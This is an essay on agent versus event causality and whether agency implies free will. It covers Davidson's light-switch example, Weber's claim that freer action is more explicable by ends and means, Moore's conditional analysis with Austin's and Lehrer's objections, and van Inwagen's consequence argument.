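# Agent causality and event causality: whether agency implies free will, and how action is explained

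## Two kinds of causal claim and the question of freedom

Agent causality and event causality are two accounts of what causes an action. On the event-causal account, earlier events and states cause an action, just as they cause other events. For example, a person wants something and believes that a certain movement will get it, and the want and the belief cause the body to move. On the agent-causal account, the person causes the movement, and this cannot be reduced to events inside the person causing it.

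The difference matters to the question of free will. If earlier events cause an action, and still earlier events cause those, the chain seems to run back past the person's birth, so it is hard to see how the person could have done anything else. The difference also matters to historians and social scientists, who explain what people did. Max Weber argued early in the twentieth century that the freer an action is, the better one can explain it by ends and means. Some seventy years later, the sociologist Anthony Giddens contrasted agent causality with event causality and made "could have acted otherwise" part of the meaning of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines agency as the exercise of a capacity to act, though many writers also use the word for the capacity itself.

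### One switch, described twice

A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that someone is home. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onward, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) argues that these are four descriptions of a single action.

The example can be described as a chain of events. The man's wish for light and his belief about the switch cause his finger to move. This movement causes the switch to flip, the flipping causes the bulb to glow, and the glow alerts the prowler. In a passage reproduced by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), Frederick Stoutland says this kind of chain is central to Davidson's account of action, in which beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, and these cause events outside the body. Every link joins one event or state to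 another, and the man is included only as the place where some of them occur.

The flipping can also be treated as something he did. He flipped the switch because he wanted the light on. That reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though, if Davidson is right, the flipping and the alerting were the same event. A reason explains an action only under descriptions that connect with what made it seem worth doing to the agent, whereas a spark that causes a fire does so however the two are described.

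Philosophers disagree about how many actions the man performed. Hornsby prefers to speak of one action and several things done in it, while Alvin Goldman treats alerting the prowler as a further action, which flipping the switch "generates". The number of actions makes no difference to the question of freedom. Davidson and Goldman agree that alerting the prowler is something the man did, even though he did not intend to do it. For Davidson, it is enough that what he did was intentional under some description.

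Davidson borrows the term "accordion effect" from Joel Feinberg to describe how the consequences of an action also count as things the agent did. Once the man has moved his finger, he has also flicked the switch, lit the room and alerted the prowler. But the effect applies only if he did something intentionally. If he trips on the rug and falls against the switch, the same events follow, but the lighting of the room only happened through him and is not something he did. (Davidson's own example is a naval officer whom a wave throws against a button, causing a torpedo to sink the *Bismarck*.) The difference between the two cases must therefore lie in what happened before the switch was flicked, in how the man's body came to move.

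### What moves the finger

Event causality is the relation between two events when one causes the other. We often name a thing when we mean an event. For example, "the brick broke the window" is short for a sentence about the brick's movement. Someone who thinks all causation is event causation will likewise treat "the man moved his finger" as short for a sentence about his wanting and believing. Agent causality is causation by the person, conceived as a thing that lasts through time, and it can't be restated as causation by events. Richard Taylor defended the idea in the 1960s, and Davidson thought it explained nothing. The event-causal account has by far the most adherents today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in part because it requires no kind of cause that the rest of nature lacks.

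The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume could find no observable tie between a cause and its effect, only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. If causation is only this regularity, causes must be things that recur, and events fit that description much better than persons do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) reports that some recent philosophers blame Hume for the habit of treating causation as a relation between events.

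In 1788, Thomas Reid argued that a decision of the will is an effect, and so needs a cause with the power to produce it. If the person whose will it is caused the decision, he acted freely and the credit or blame is his. Otherwise some other being caused it, and the deed belongs to that being. Reid called the person's power "active power", which a spark lacks, and added that a power to produce an effect includes the power not to produce it.

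In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished causality according to the laws of nature from "causality through freedom", a power to begin a series of events without an earlier event causing it to begin. He argued that this power need not contradict natural law, because the same act can belong both to the world as it appears, where every event has a prior cause, and to the person as he is in himself. He did not claim to have proved that anyone has this power.

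Philosophers had raised objections long before either man wrote. Thomas Hobbes complained that treating the agent, rather than his motives, as the cause of his actions places a human animal outside the natural order. John Locke thought it absurd to ask whether a man is free to will what he wills, since that would require a second will to direct the first, and a third to direct the second. Locke's regress damages the view that a free choice must itself be chosen. It does less harm to Reid's view that the person, rather than a further act of will, causes the choice, but Hobbes's complaint is harder to answer.

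### Determinism, and what it leaves open

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* formulates it as the claim that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that the man flips his switch tonight.

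This is a much bigger claim than that his wish for light caused him to flip the switch. The same entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because there is football on television and he is a bit thirsty. These immediate causes look like his reasons for going, and they hardly threaten his freedom. The worry about freedom arises from causes that were in place before he was born.

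Determinism also differs from fatalism, the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Under determinism, what people do helps bring about later events. Determinism is also distinct from predictability, since a system can obey strict laws and still be unpredictable to any finite predictor, as chaotic systems are. Nobody has settled whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics has deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and philosophers who doubt that exceptionless laws of nature exist, such as Nancy Cartwright, have to count determinism false. Followers of Hume take laws to be summaries of everything that happens, including human actions, so the laws do not force anyone to act. Yet it still sounds wrong to claim that a man could have left the switch alone and that, if he had, one of the actual laws of physics would not have been a law.

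Knowing which kind of cause someone believes in does not tell us what they think about freedom. Event causality does not require determinism. Many philosophers now accept, partly because of quantum physics and partly because of a 1971 essay by Elizabeth Anscombe, that one event can cause another without making it inevitable. Robert Kane can therefore hold that an agent's reasons cause a free choice and that the choice was still open. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin, meanwhile, have tried to combine agent causality with the view that free will is compatible with determinism.

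Compatibilists hold that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Most of the major early modern philosophers were compatibilists; Spinoza, Reid and Kant were the clear exceptions. Some compatibilists, including Hume, also held that freedom requires determinism. Incompatibilists divide into libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), who believe that people have free will, and sceptics, who believe that nobody has it.

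### Three things called freedom

"Free will" refers to a significant kind of control over one's actions, and writers have meant at least three things by it.

A person has an **undetermined will** if nothing earlier settles what they will choose. Epicurus taught that atoms occasionally swerve from their paths, and many readers have thought he meant this to make room for free choice, though scholars dispute it. Around 1300, John Duns Scotus held that nothing other than the will is the total cause of its willing.

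Another kind of freedom is the **ability to do otherwise**. Aristotle said that human beings have the power to act or not to act. The man at the switch has this freedom if he could have left the switch alone.

The last is **direction by one's own deliberation**, which is the freedom Weber had in mind. Plato located freedom in self-mastery, with reason in charge of the appetites. The Stoic Chrysippus believed that causes determine every choice, but still counted an action as "up to" the person when it came from that person's own view of the options rather than from outside compulsion.

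The three do not always occur together. Suppose that an undetermined event in the man's nervous system makes his hand jerk against the switch. He does not direct the movement. Or suppose that he is so terrified of the dark that he cannot choose to leave the light off. He flips the switch and wants to, but he seems to have no alternative. Finally, suppose that he lives in a deterministic world and stands in the hall for a minute, thinking about the electricity bill and the stairs he fell down last winter, before he reaches for the switch. His own deliberation directs the act, and his will is determined. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether he could have done otherwise, and describing the case in more detail will not settle the disagreement.

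The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against conflating moral responsibility with free will, though the two are closely related. Some philosophers, however, define free will as whatever control a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame. On that definition, it would be strange if agency implied free will, because a two-year-old who flips a switch does something, but nobody thinks she deserves blame for it in the full sense that an adult can.

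### From agency to free will in four steps

The case for saying that agency does imply free will goes like this:

1. To act is to be a cause of what happens.
2. Whoever acts could have acted otherwise.
3. That ability requires a future that is not already fixed.
4. So agency implies free will.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. A falling rock causes things and could not have done otherwise. Step 2 would follow if the causal claim were about agent causality in Reid's sense, in which an agent is a special sort of cause, with a power to hold back as well as to produce. If the claim is about event causality, and the man's wish for light causes his finger to move in the way that a spark causes a fire, it supplies no such power, and step 2 needs other support.

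The strength of the conclusion depends on step 3. Someone who is content to call the ability to do otherwise "free will", whatever that ability turns out to require, can stop after step 2. Adding step 3 implies that if determinism is true, nobody has ever acted. One can also argue in reverse that since people plainly do act, determinism is false. This draws a conclusion about physics from the meaning of a word, which is a reason to suspect step 2 or step 3.

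The plausibility of step 2 also depends on how widely one uses the word "agent". On the usual conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. But Barandiaran and colleagues, in a 2009 proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, count a bacterium as a minimal agent because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. Step 2 would be hard to defend if it applied to bacteria.

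Different camps get off at different points:

- Non-causal theorists, such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, reject step 1 for the act of will itself, which they take to be active by its own nature and not through causing anything.
- Adherents of the standard event-causal theory accept step 1 if "the agent causes" is short for "the agent's mental states cause", but they can do without step 2, because on their theory the right causes are enough to make a movement an action.
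- Philosophers persuaded by Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments of 1969 reject step 2, on the ground that a person can decide and act on his own even when a hidden device would have blocked every alternative.
- Classical compatibilists from Hobbes to A. J. Ayer reject step 3, because they think it sufficient for the ability that the man would have left the switch alone if he had chosen to.
- Libertarians accept step 3, at least for the ability that free will involves, but they can reject step 2 as a claim about all action, since the man with a terror of the dark seems to act without acting freely.
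- Sceptics such as Galen Strawson, who argues that free will would take an endless series of earlier choices about what sort of person to be, must block the argument before step 4 unless they are ready to say that nobody acts.

Spinoza denied free will outright, but he still allowed that people determine themselves, some more than others, to the degree that true ideas govern their emotions.

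## Weber, 1903 to 1922: freer action is easier to explain

Max Weber, who trained in law, taught economics and became one of the founders of sociology, agreed with Spinoza that freedom comes in degrees and that strong passion reduces it. In *Roscher und Knies* (1903–1906), he argued that freer action is easier to explain. The long essay is named after Wilhelm Roscher and Karl Knies, two economists of the older German historical school. Weber was responding to the many German historians and economists of his day who believed that people's free will makes their actions impossible to calculate, and that a science of human action therefore can't look for causes as physics does.

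### Knies and the incalculable will

Knies published his main book on method in 1853. He held that economics deals with people acting under conditions they have not chosen, such as soil, climate and inherited institutions. He attributed necessity to the conditions and free will to the action. This could have been a harmless contrast between what people aim at and what they have to work with, but Knies also assumed that anything with a cause falls under a law. He therefore ended up contrasting events that obey laws with free actions that obey none and cannot be calculated. He said that natural laws operate *in* economic life but are not laws *of* economic life, because people's free will also affects it.

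Weber found the same idea in the work of later German historians. Paul Hinneberg had called freedom the basic question of all the human sciences. Friedrich Meinecke wrote of an unknown X in each person, an irrational remainder he called an inner sanctuary. Heinrich von Treitschke spoke with some reverence of the "riddle" of personality. Weber remarked that on this view human action has its special standing because nobody can explain it.

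Knies thought that free actions have a cause, the individual substance of the person, which is a unity that no science can take apart into separate drives. This is nearer to agent causality than to Epicurus's swerving atoms, since the whole person produces the act. Weber rejected this version too. He argued that a "creative" personality intervenes in events no more creatively than a geographical condition or a natural process can. The chemistry that forms a diamond produces something new in the same formal sense as the chain of motives that leads from a prophet's visions to a new religion. Either is creative only because people value the result. This argument counts against reading Weber as a forerunner of agent causality.

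### Rocks, dice and a Prussian king

Weber first answered the claim that human action is incalculable by saying that people calculate it all the time. An officer giving a command, a legislature passing a penal law and anyone talking to another person all count on producing particular effects in other minds. Like a bridge builder or a cattle breeder, they need only as much accuracy as their purpose demands, not certainty. We can predict what somebody we know will do with much more certainty than we can predict the weather.

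Weber then asked how well we explain particular events in nature. In his example, a storm tears a block of stone from a cliff and it shatters below. Mechanics can explain why the block fell, roughly in which direction, and perhaps roughly how badly it broke. Nobody can explain why it broke into exactly that number of splinters, with those shapes, lying in that pattern. The evidence of the causes is gone, and nobody would have a reason to reconstruct them anyway. We settle for the judgement that nothing about the heap contradicts the laws we know. We may well believe that everything had to happen exactly as it did, but we assume this rather than infer it from the heap. Weber concluded that judgements of necessity about particular events are the exception in geography and biology as much as in history.

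We can often explain a single human action better than a single throw of a die. Nobody can say why a fair die shows a six on one particular throw, and only over a great many throws do we expect anything definite, that each face will come up about equally often. Frederick the Great's decision to go to war in 1756 was also a single, highly individual event, but given what he wanted and what he believed about his situation, rightly or wrongly, we find that he had sufficient motive for it. Weber says that a motive gives us, in one case, the kind of satisfaction that we get from dice only in large numbers, though he does not say that Frederick had to go to war.

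Emotion need not prevent such an explanation, because if we know a man's character we can often see what his anger would lead him to do. We cannot explain an act when someone reacts so senselessly that no motive makes sense of it, as Weber thought Frederick William IV of Prussia sometimes did. We then know as little about the act as about the pattern of the splinters. In ordinary judgement, we take such incalculable conduct as a sign that the person was not acting of his own free will.

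Weber thought historians look for reasons as well as regularities, so he did not want calculability for its own sake. Suppose statisticians proved that everyone who had ever been in a certain situation had reacted in exactly the same way, so that we could calculate the next reaction in the strictest sense. We would still not understand why anybody reacts like that until we could reconstruct the motive in imagination.

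### The reversal

According to Weber, an agent's choice of means to an end is easy to follow because the agent relies on a rule of experience about what leads to what, and an onlooker who knows the rule can retrace the choice. The explanation is then conditional. Given that the agent intended *x*, he had to choose *y*, or one of *y*, *y′* and *y″*, by the known rules of what leads to *x*. A purpose usually leaves more than one means open, but only a few.

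Weber concluded from this that a decision is "freer" the more it rests on the agent's own considerations, undistorted by outer compulsion or feelings the agent cannot master. The freer the decision, the more completely the agent's motive fits the categories of end and means, other things being equal. The better the motive fits, the further a rational analysis can go, and the more both the agent and the scholar studying him depend on knowledge of causal rules. Weber adds that the freer agent is therefore also more "determined" with respect to the means.

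Weber writes that the free decision rests on *Erwägungen*, "considerations". "Conscious, willed purposes" is a paraphrase, and the difference matters because someone can have a conscious purpose and still act under compulsion, as a man does when he hands his wallet to a robber to stay alive. Weber does write of clearly conscious and willed purposes five pages earlier, but there he is describing action that is especially easy to understand.

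"Determined" here means that a person's purpose and situation together leave few sensible options, not that determinism is true. Someone who wants to cross a river with only one bridge is determined in this sense even if the laws of physics leave many futures possible.

Weber illustrates the thesis with a manufacturer fighting off competitors and a broker on the stock exchange. Believing in his own free will helps neither of them much, because each must follow definite rules of business or be ruined. If one of them breaks these rules to his own obvious harm, we look for an explanation, and we might consider that he lacked free will. Weber argues that the laws of economic theory presuppose free will, in every sense that an empirical science can give the term, because they describe what follows if people act rationally.

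Weber called the laws of economic theory ideal types, meaning deliberately simplified constructions that one compares with actual conduct to see where it departs from the rational course. He did not assume that people always act rationally. An ideal type that misdescribes one case, because the people involved did not have the purposes built into it, may still fit the next, whereas a single definite failure refutes a supposed law of nature.

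The example of the manufacturer is hard to reconcile with the definition of freedom, however. The threat of bankruptcy looks much like outer compulsion, and Weber does not distinguish it here from a robber's threat. Wherever one draws the line, the man who gives up his wallet is a problem for the thesis, because his act is about as easy to explain by ends and means as an act can be. Compulsion can make a person's conduct less free without making it any harder to explain. An action seems to be intelligible because the person considered their options, and people can do that very carefully under threat.

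Weber also used the thesis to attack the romantic idea of personality behind Treitschke's riddle. The romantics looked for the essence of a person in the obscure depths of temperament and mood, but Weber objected that humans share these with animals. He thought personality consists in a constant inner relation to certain ultimate values, which the person turns into purposes and acts on. He argued from experience that when we act on irrational impulses, we feel pushed, or at least do not feel that the action comes from our own will.

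He developed this appeal in a 1906 essay on Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity (translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, 1949). He writes there that we have the strongest "feeling of freedom" when we are conscious of acting rationally, which means pursuing a clear end by the best means we know of, without physical or psychic coercion, passion or accidental confusion. In his view, only the insane are as incalculable as the blind forces of nature. Historians treat the last decrees of the mad Tsar Paul of Russia much as they treat the storm that broke up the Spanish Armada. They do not look into his motives, but this is certainly not because they think he was free.

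A feeling of freedom shows what people are inclined to call free, but not that they have any particular power, and Weber does not claim otherwise. He also knew that people rarely fit the description. If everyone always acted in this way, he says, historians could infer the end directly from the means and would have little left to do. But prejudice, error, temperament and mood constantly disturb people's conduct. Even so, historians who complain about the irrationality of human action should compare it with the rockfall rather than with an ideal of perfectly purposeful conduct.

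### Effecting and rule

Weber insisted that finding a person's motive is causal explanation in exactly the same logical sense as explaining an individual event in nature. What he meant depends on *Roscher und Knies*, where he divides the idea of causality into two components. One is effecting (*Wirken*), a dynamic bond through which one thing brings about something qualitatively different. The other is rule, the idea that things of one kind regularly follow things of another.

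Not every science needs both the idea of effecting and the idea of a rule. Physicists who describe a process by a mathematical equation don't need effecting, because an equation relates quantities and nothing in it produces anything. At the opposite extreme, someone who thinks of the whole history of the universe as a single unrepeatable process has no use for rules, because a rule needs more than one case. They keep only the idea that each new state came out of the previous one. Historians and social scientists work between these extremes and use both ideas. They treat conditions and changes as effects and causes of one another, and they use rules of experience to make particular connections intelligible.

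Weber thus keeps the tie between cause and effect that Hume could not find, but in his account plagues, floods and invasions bring things about just as people's decisions do. This puts him on the side of event causality, with motives and decisions among the causes. In the essay on Meyer, he considers a modest sense of "free will". It would mean only that a decision, itself the result of sufficient causes, makes a difference to what happens next, and no strict determinist would seriously deny that.

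Weber thought that historians could test neither determinism nor free will in any more ambitious sense. To prove that a concrete event had to happen exactly as it did, they would need to know infinitely many circumstances, so they can show only that a certain causal connection existed. This doesn't support the idea of an undetermined will, since it is equally true of the rockfall. A historian who rejects determinism on religious grounds can write history just as good as one who accepts it, as long as he explains people's actions by intelligible motives and checks those motives against the evidence.

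Weber claims only that historians don't need a view on the matter, which is not quite compatibilism. Still, his definition of a free decision allows for such decisions in a deterministic world.

Weber also kept moral responsibility out of historical explanation. He says that knowing one's motive had causes makes no difference to one's conscience, just as a botched picture is no better for having been as fully determined as the Sistine Chapel. Judging whether historical figures were responsible for what they did is legitimate, but a historian who makes that judgment part of the explanation, like one who appeals to a miracle, has stopped doing empirical science.

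### What would have followed: the battle of Marathon

Meyer had written that the Seven Years War resulted from a decision by Frederick the Great and the war of 1866 from one by Bismarck, and that both men could have decided differently. He added that nobody can answer whether the wars would still have broken out, and that asking is superfluous. Weber replied that a historian who calls Bismarck's decision important is already answering a question of this sort, because calling it important means that, without it, things would have gone differently in some respect that matters to us. Weber called assigning an outcome to a cause on these grounds "causal imputation" (*Zurechnung*).

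When he wasn't theorising, Meyer too made judgements about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Two shots set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, and Meyer thought it historically irrelevant who had fired them, because in that situation any other accident would have started the conflict without them.

Weber's main example is the battle of Marathon in 490 BC, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army. Nobody, in his opinion, had described the significance of the Persian Wars better than Meyer, who saw two ways in which Greek culture could have developed. Under a Persian protectorate, the mysteries and oracles might have grown into a culture dominated by religion, since the Persians used national religions as instruments of rule wherever they could, as they did among the Jews. The Athenian victory made possible the building of the Athenian fleet, the later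 war of liberation, and an independent, worldly Greek culture with its drama and its historical writing. The reasoning behind a claim like this goes as follows:

1. Break the historical situation down into components and pick out the one whose importance is in dispute, here the victory at Marathon.
2. Imagine that component absent or different, and keep the others.
3. Apply to the others what experience teaches about how people tend to act in such conditions.
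4. Ask whether the outcome that interests us would still have been likely.

If it would not, the victory was one of its causes. If the remaining facts, such as the oracles and the Persian policy on religion, could have led to a theocracy by the general rules of experience, then a Greek theocracy was "objectively possible". Had it come about, those facts would have been its "adequate causes". "Possible" here expresses knowledge of the facts of the situation and of the rules that connect such facts with their usual results, rather than ignorance, as when somebody at a station says it is possible that the train has already left.

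Weber took these concepts from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, whose 1888 work had already interested specialists in criminal law, because courts have to decide whether an action caused an injury. *The Causality of Freedom* (2023), an article in the journal *Human Studies*, argues that Weber also knew von Kries's analysis of the rationally intending person in criminal law well, and that this analysis was highly significant for Weber's sociology of subjective understanding. Weber noted that a court, after settling the cause, goes on to ask about guilt, and so about what the accused intended and could foresee, while the historian's inquiry ends with the cause.

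The argument depends on the third step, and for Marathon the rules are weak. They are generalisations about empires and priests, with the Jews under Persian rule as the nearest parallel. Weber knew that historians would call such judgements uncertain, and that many would say they worked by intuition and never made them. He answered that how a historian arrives at an idea does not affect how he must defend it, and that once somebody challenges a causal claim, only this kind of reasoning can support it. He seems right about the form of the argument, but that does not make anyone much surer what Greece would have been like under Persian rule.

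Causal imputation also requires less than Meyer thought. Meyer said that Bismarck *could have* decided differently, but Weber needs only to ask what *would have* followed if Bismarck had. Weber points out that the alternative was impossible under strict determinism, but he holds that the question is still worth asking. We can ask the same question about a storm, which nobody thinks is able to do otherwise.

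Weber did think possibility plays a part in action, but only in how the agent sees his choice. Someone acting rationally considers the courses open to him and their likely results, and would never act if his own action seemed to him necessary rather than merely possible. This holds whether or not determinism is true.

We can use the same reasoning to explain our own conduct, even when it is hardly rational. A mother cuffs her child, and her husband objects. She says she wouldn't have done it if she hadn't just quarrelled with the cook, and that he knows she isn't usually like that. Without realising it, she has imagined the situation without the quarrel and applied a rule about her normal motives. She has concluded that the blow was an "accidental" result of the child's behaviour and not an "adequately" caused one.

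### Habit, affect and the four types of action

Weber distinguished four types of social action in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. (The first part appeared in English in 1947 as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*.) In instrumentally rational action, a person uses his expectations of how things and other people will behave to reach ends he has weighed up. In value-rational action, he acts because he believes the act is worth doing for its own sake, whatever its chances of success, like a pacifist who refuses to serve although he knows the war will go on without him. *The Max Weber Dictionary* summarises affectual action as action that the actor's emotions determine. Traditional action comes from ingrained habit.

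Weber counted behaviour as action if the person attaches a meaning to it. He considered purely habitual and purely emotional behaviour borderline cases that often fell outside this definition. He also said that most everyday conduct comes close to the habitual type, so he was least sure of calling the most common kind of conduct action. Giddens later disagreed with him on this point.

Under the definition of freedom in *Roscher und Knies*, instrumentally rational action is the freest of these types, and affectual action is more or less free depending on whether the person could have mastered the feeling. Habit is harder to place. A man who takes his usual road to work isn't forced to or driven by passion, but he doesn't deliberate either. His conduct is highly predictable, but not because it is free in Weber's sense. Weber can reply that his thesis is about how well ends and means explain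 an action, and that predicting an action by a rule is not enough to understand it. This reply is fair, and it also means that predictability is not a measure of freedom.

Under this typology, a person can act without acting freely, at least in the only sense of freedom that Weber allowed into empirical science. Someone who lashes out in a rage, or does what his family has always done, may still be acting, as long as he attaches some meaning to what he does.

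### How much of the thesis is definition

In the essay on Meyer, Weber writes of action that is "free", *i.e.* rational. If that is a definition, his thesis comes close to saying that rational action is the easiest to explain rationally. It still answers Knies well, because it shows that one ordinary and important kind of freedom has nothing to do with being incalculable. The thesis also includes the falsifiable claim that an onlooker who knows the agent's aims and circumstances can retrace the agent's considerations. Often he can, but a poker player may have an excellent reason to bluff at random, and that reason will not explain why he bluffed on one hand and folded on the next.

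Free but irrational acts are more troublesome for Weber's thesis. Suppose a woman who has given up smoking calmly accepts a cigarette she thinks she ought to refuse. Nobody is forcing her, and she could have resisted the craving. Since Weber's definition excludes only *irresistible* affects, her decision seems to count as free, yet it fits her own ends worse than a refusal would have. Weber could treat the case as an exception allowed by his "other things being equal". Or he could say that the craving had clouded her considerations after all, so she was less free than she seemed. But if he says this about every irrational act, he protects the thesis only by letting nothing count against it.

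The thesis also doesn't explain where a person's ends come from. A free agent is "determined" only in the choice of means, once the end is set. In his 1917 essay on value judgements, as his translator Henry Finch summarises it, Weber described human life as a series of ultimate decisions by which the soul "chooses its own fate". Many people would call such a choice, for example between a religious vocation and a political one, the freest that anyone makes. The scheme of ends and means can't explain it, because there is no further end from which to derive the choice.

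Weber can explain a person's later choices by his constant relation to certain values, but this assumes that he already has those values. A historian can also ask how he came by them, and *Roscher und Knies* allows for explanations in terms of inherited disposition, upbringing and the events of a life. These may well be good explanations, but they account for a man's values in the same way as his temperament, and the more they explain, the less his own considerations can explain.

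Interpreters have responded to this differently. In his foreword to the English translation, Edward Shils says Weber strongly believed that human dignity consists in the capacity for rational self-determination, which joins freedom and reason in one ideal. Donald Levine was more cautious. According to *Weber's Challenge to Political Thought*, he thought Weber's approach centered on putting the modern ideals of freedom and rationality carefully into context, and that Weber did not describe the modern age in one uniform way. If Levine is right, we have no reason to expect the stockbroker's freedom to be the same as that of the soul choosing its fate.

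*The Causality of Freedom* also discusses recent scholarship that treats Weber as a probabilist, whose theory of action rests on *Chance*, the likelihood that people will act in a certain way. This reading fits Weber's account of Frederick the Great, whose aims and beliefs gave him sufficient motive for war without making war necessary. It also makes the thesis less paradoxical, because explaining a free decision then means showing that the person was likely to make it, given their aims, even though they might not have.

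## What "could have acted otherwise" means: the debate from 1912

Meyer said that Bismarck could have decided against war, and Weber replied that a historian needs to ask only what would have happened if he had. In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that when we say a woman could have done otherwise, we may mean only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. If it is right, people can often do otherwise even in a deterministic world, because a different choice would have caused a different action.

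### "If she had chosen"

Moore started from distinctions that everyone makes. He had neither walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning nor run two miles in five, but he could have walked the mile and could not have run the two miles. A cat that stays on the ground all afternoon could have climbed the tree, but a dog could not. Anyone who says without qualification that nothing could have happened except what did happen has to deny these differences. Moore thought that people say this because they overlook an ambiguity in "could". Perhaps in one sense nothing can happen unless its causes are in place, but in an everyday sense he could have walked the mile. The conditional analysis tries to capture this everyday sense.

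The analysis also distinguishes crime from disease. A man who commits a crime would often have avoided it if he had chosen to, while a man who catches a disease would often have caught it whatever he chose. Blame and punishment can influence choices, so Moore saw a reason to treat the two men differently even if both the crime and the disease had causes.

Moore expected people to object that freedom also requires that the person could have *chosen* differently. He applied the analysis again, taking this to mean that she would have chosen differently if she had chosen to make that choice, for instance by making an effort. He found no conclusive argument that freedom requires anything further, but he ended his chapter unsure whether it does. According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), the analysis was widely accepted among naturalistically inclined analytic philosophers until J. L. Austin and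 Keith Lehrer criticised it.

### Austin's missed putt

In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the Oxford philosopher Austin argues from ordinary speech that the "if" in "I could have if I had chosen" doesn't introduce a cause. From "If I run, I pant", where running causes the panting, we can infer that if I am not panting, I am not running, but we can't infer that I am panting. From "I can if I choose", we can infer that I can, whether I choose to or not, but nobody would infer that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Similarly, "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" doesn't mean that wanting the biscuits puts them there.

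Moore had also replaced "could have" with "would have", and Austin objected that this changes the meaning. "I would have walked a mile if I had chosen to" sounds like a boast about carrying out one's decisions, whereas "I could have walked a mile" is about one's powers or opportunities. Austin admitted that someone might still define "I could have done it" as "I would have succeeded if I had tried", and he answered that proposal in a footnote about golf.

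A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he believes he could have holed it. On the proposed definition he is wrong, because he did try, and he missed. But he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were, not about what he would have done in different ones. Further attempts may confirm his belief. Austin holds that, as traditionally understood, a human ability can sometimes fail for no reason.

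A determinist will say that something made the golfer miss, perhaps a twitch of the wrist, so he could not have holed that putt. Austin expected this reply, and attributed it to a modern belief in science that does not fit the word "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* finds that he distinguishes throughout his work between general abilities, opportunities to use them, and particular exercises of them. The golfer clearly has the general ability to hole short putts, and holing the next ten would be good evidence of it, but would not show that he was able to hole the one he missed. The example still counts against the definition, because he had the general ability, tried, and missed.

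### When she could not have chosen

In Austin's example, the agent has the ability but the conditional is false. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer described the reverse, which is worse for Moore. In a 1964 lecture, Chisholm considered a man who shoots someone. It may be true that the man would have held his fire if he had chosen to, and also true that he could not have chosen to. In that case he could not have held his fire, even though the conditional is true.

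Lehrer gave a more detailed example in 1968. Someone offers a woman a bowl of small red sweets. She has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind her of drops of blood, and she can't bring herself to choose one. If she did choose one, she would take it, since her arm works perfectly well. The following statements are consistent:

- She will take a sweet if she chooses to.
- She cannot take one unless she chooses to.
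- She does not choose to.

The last two together entail that she cannot take a sweet. The conditional is true alongside them, so it can't mean that she is able to take one. The same is true of the man so terrified of the dark that he cannot choose to leave the light off.

A defender of Moore could add that she must also have been able to choose the sweet, but then the definition contains the word it was supposed to define. Moore himself added that she would have chosen the sweet if she had chosen to choose it, but her aversion may prevent that earlier choice too. By the next phase of the dispute, many compatibilists had given up the simple versions of the analysis. However, as Sekatskaya and Schurz point out, the failure of some definitions does not show that determinism rules out alternatives, so incompatibilists still needed their own argument for that claim.

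### The consequence argument

Carl Ginet published such an argument in 1966, and the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave it its best-known form in a 1975 paper and a 1983 book. Stated informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So our acts are not up to us either.

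The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out the most discussed of van Inwagen's formal versions. Let □p mean that p is logically necessary. Let Np mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Van Inwagen reasons about N with two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is the rule that nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. Beta is the rule that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q. In van Inwagen's example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

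Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, let L be a statement of all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that a man flips his light switch tonight.

1. □((H & L) → P), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(H → (L → P)), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, the premise that nobody has a choice about the remote past.
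5. N(L → P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

The man therefore has no choice about flipping the switch. Since P can be any truth, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Van Inwagen's argument is better than the fatalist's. The fatalist wrongly infers that tomorrow's rain is necessary from the necessary truth that if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. Van Inwagen avoids this error because he assumes separately that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws of nature, then uses Beta to infer that nobody has a choice about what they entail.

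The argument also doesn't depend on what kind of thing a cause is. It has to be answered both by those who think that persons cause their actions and by those who think that wants and beliefs cause them. Its conclusion is only that people have no choice about what they do, which leaves open whether they act at all.

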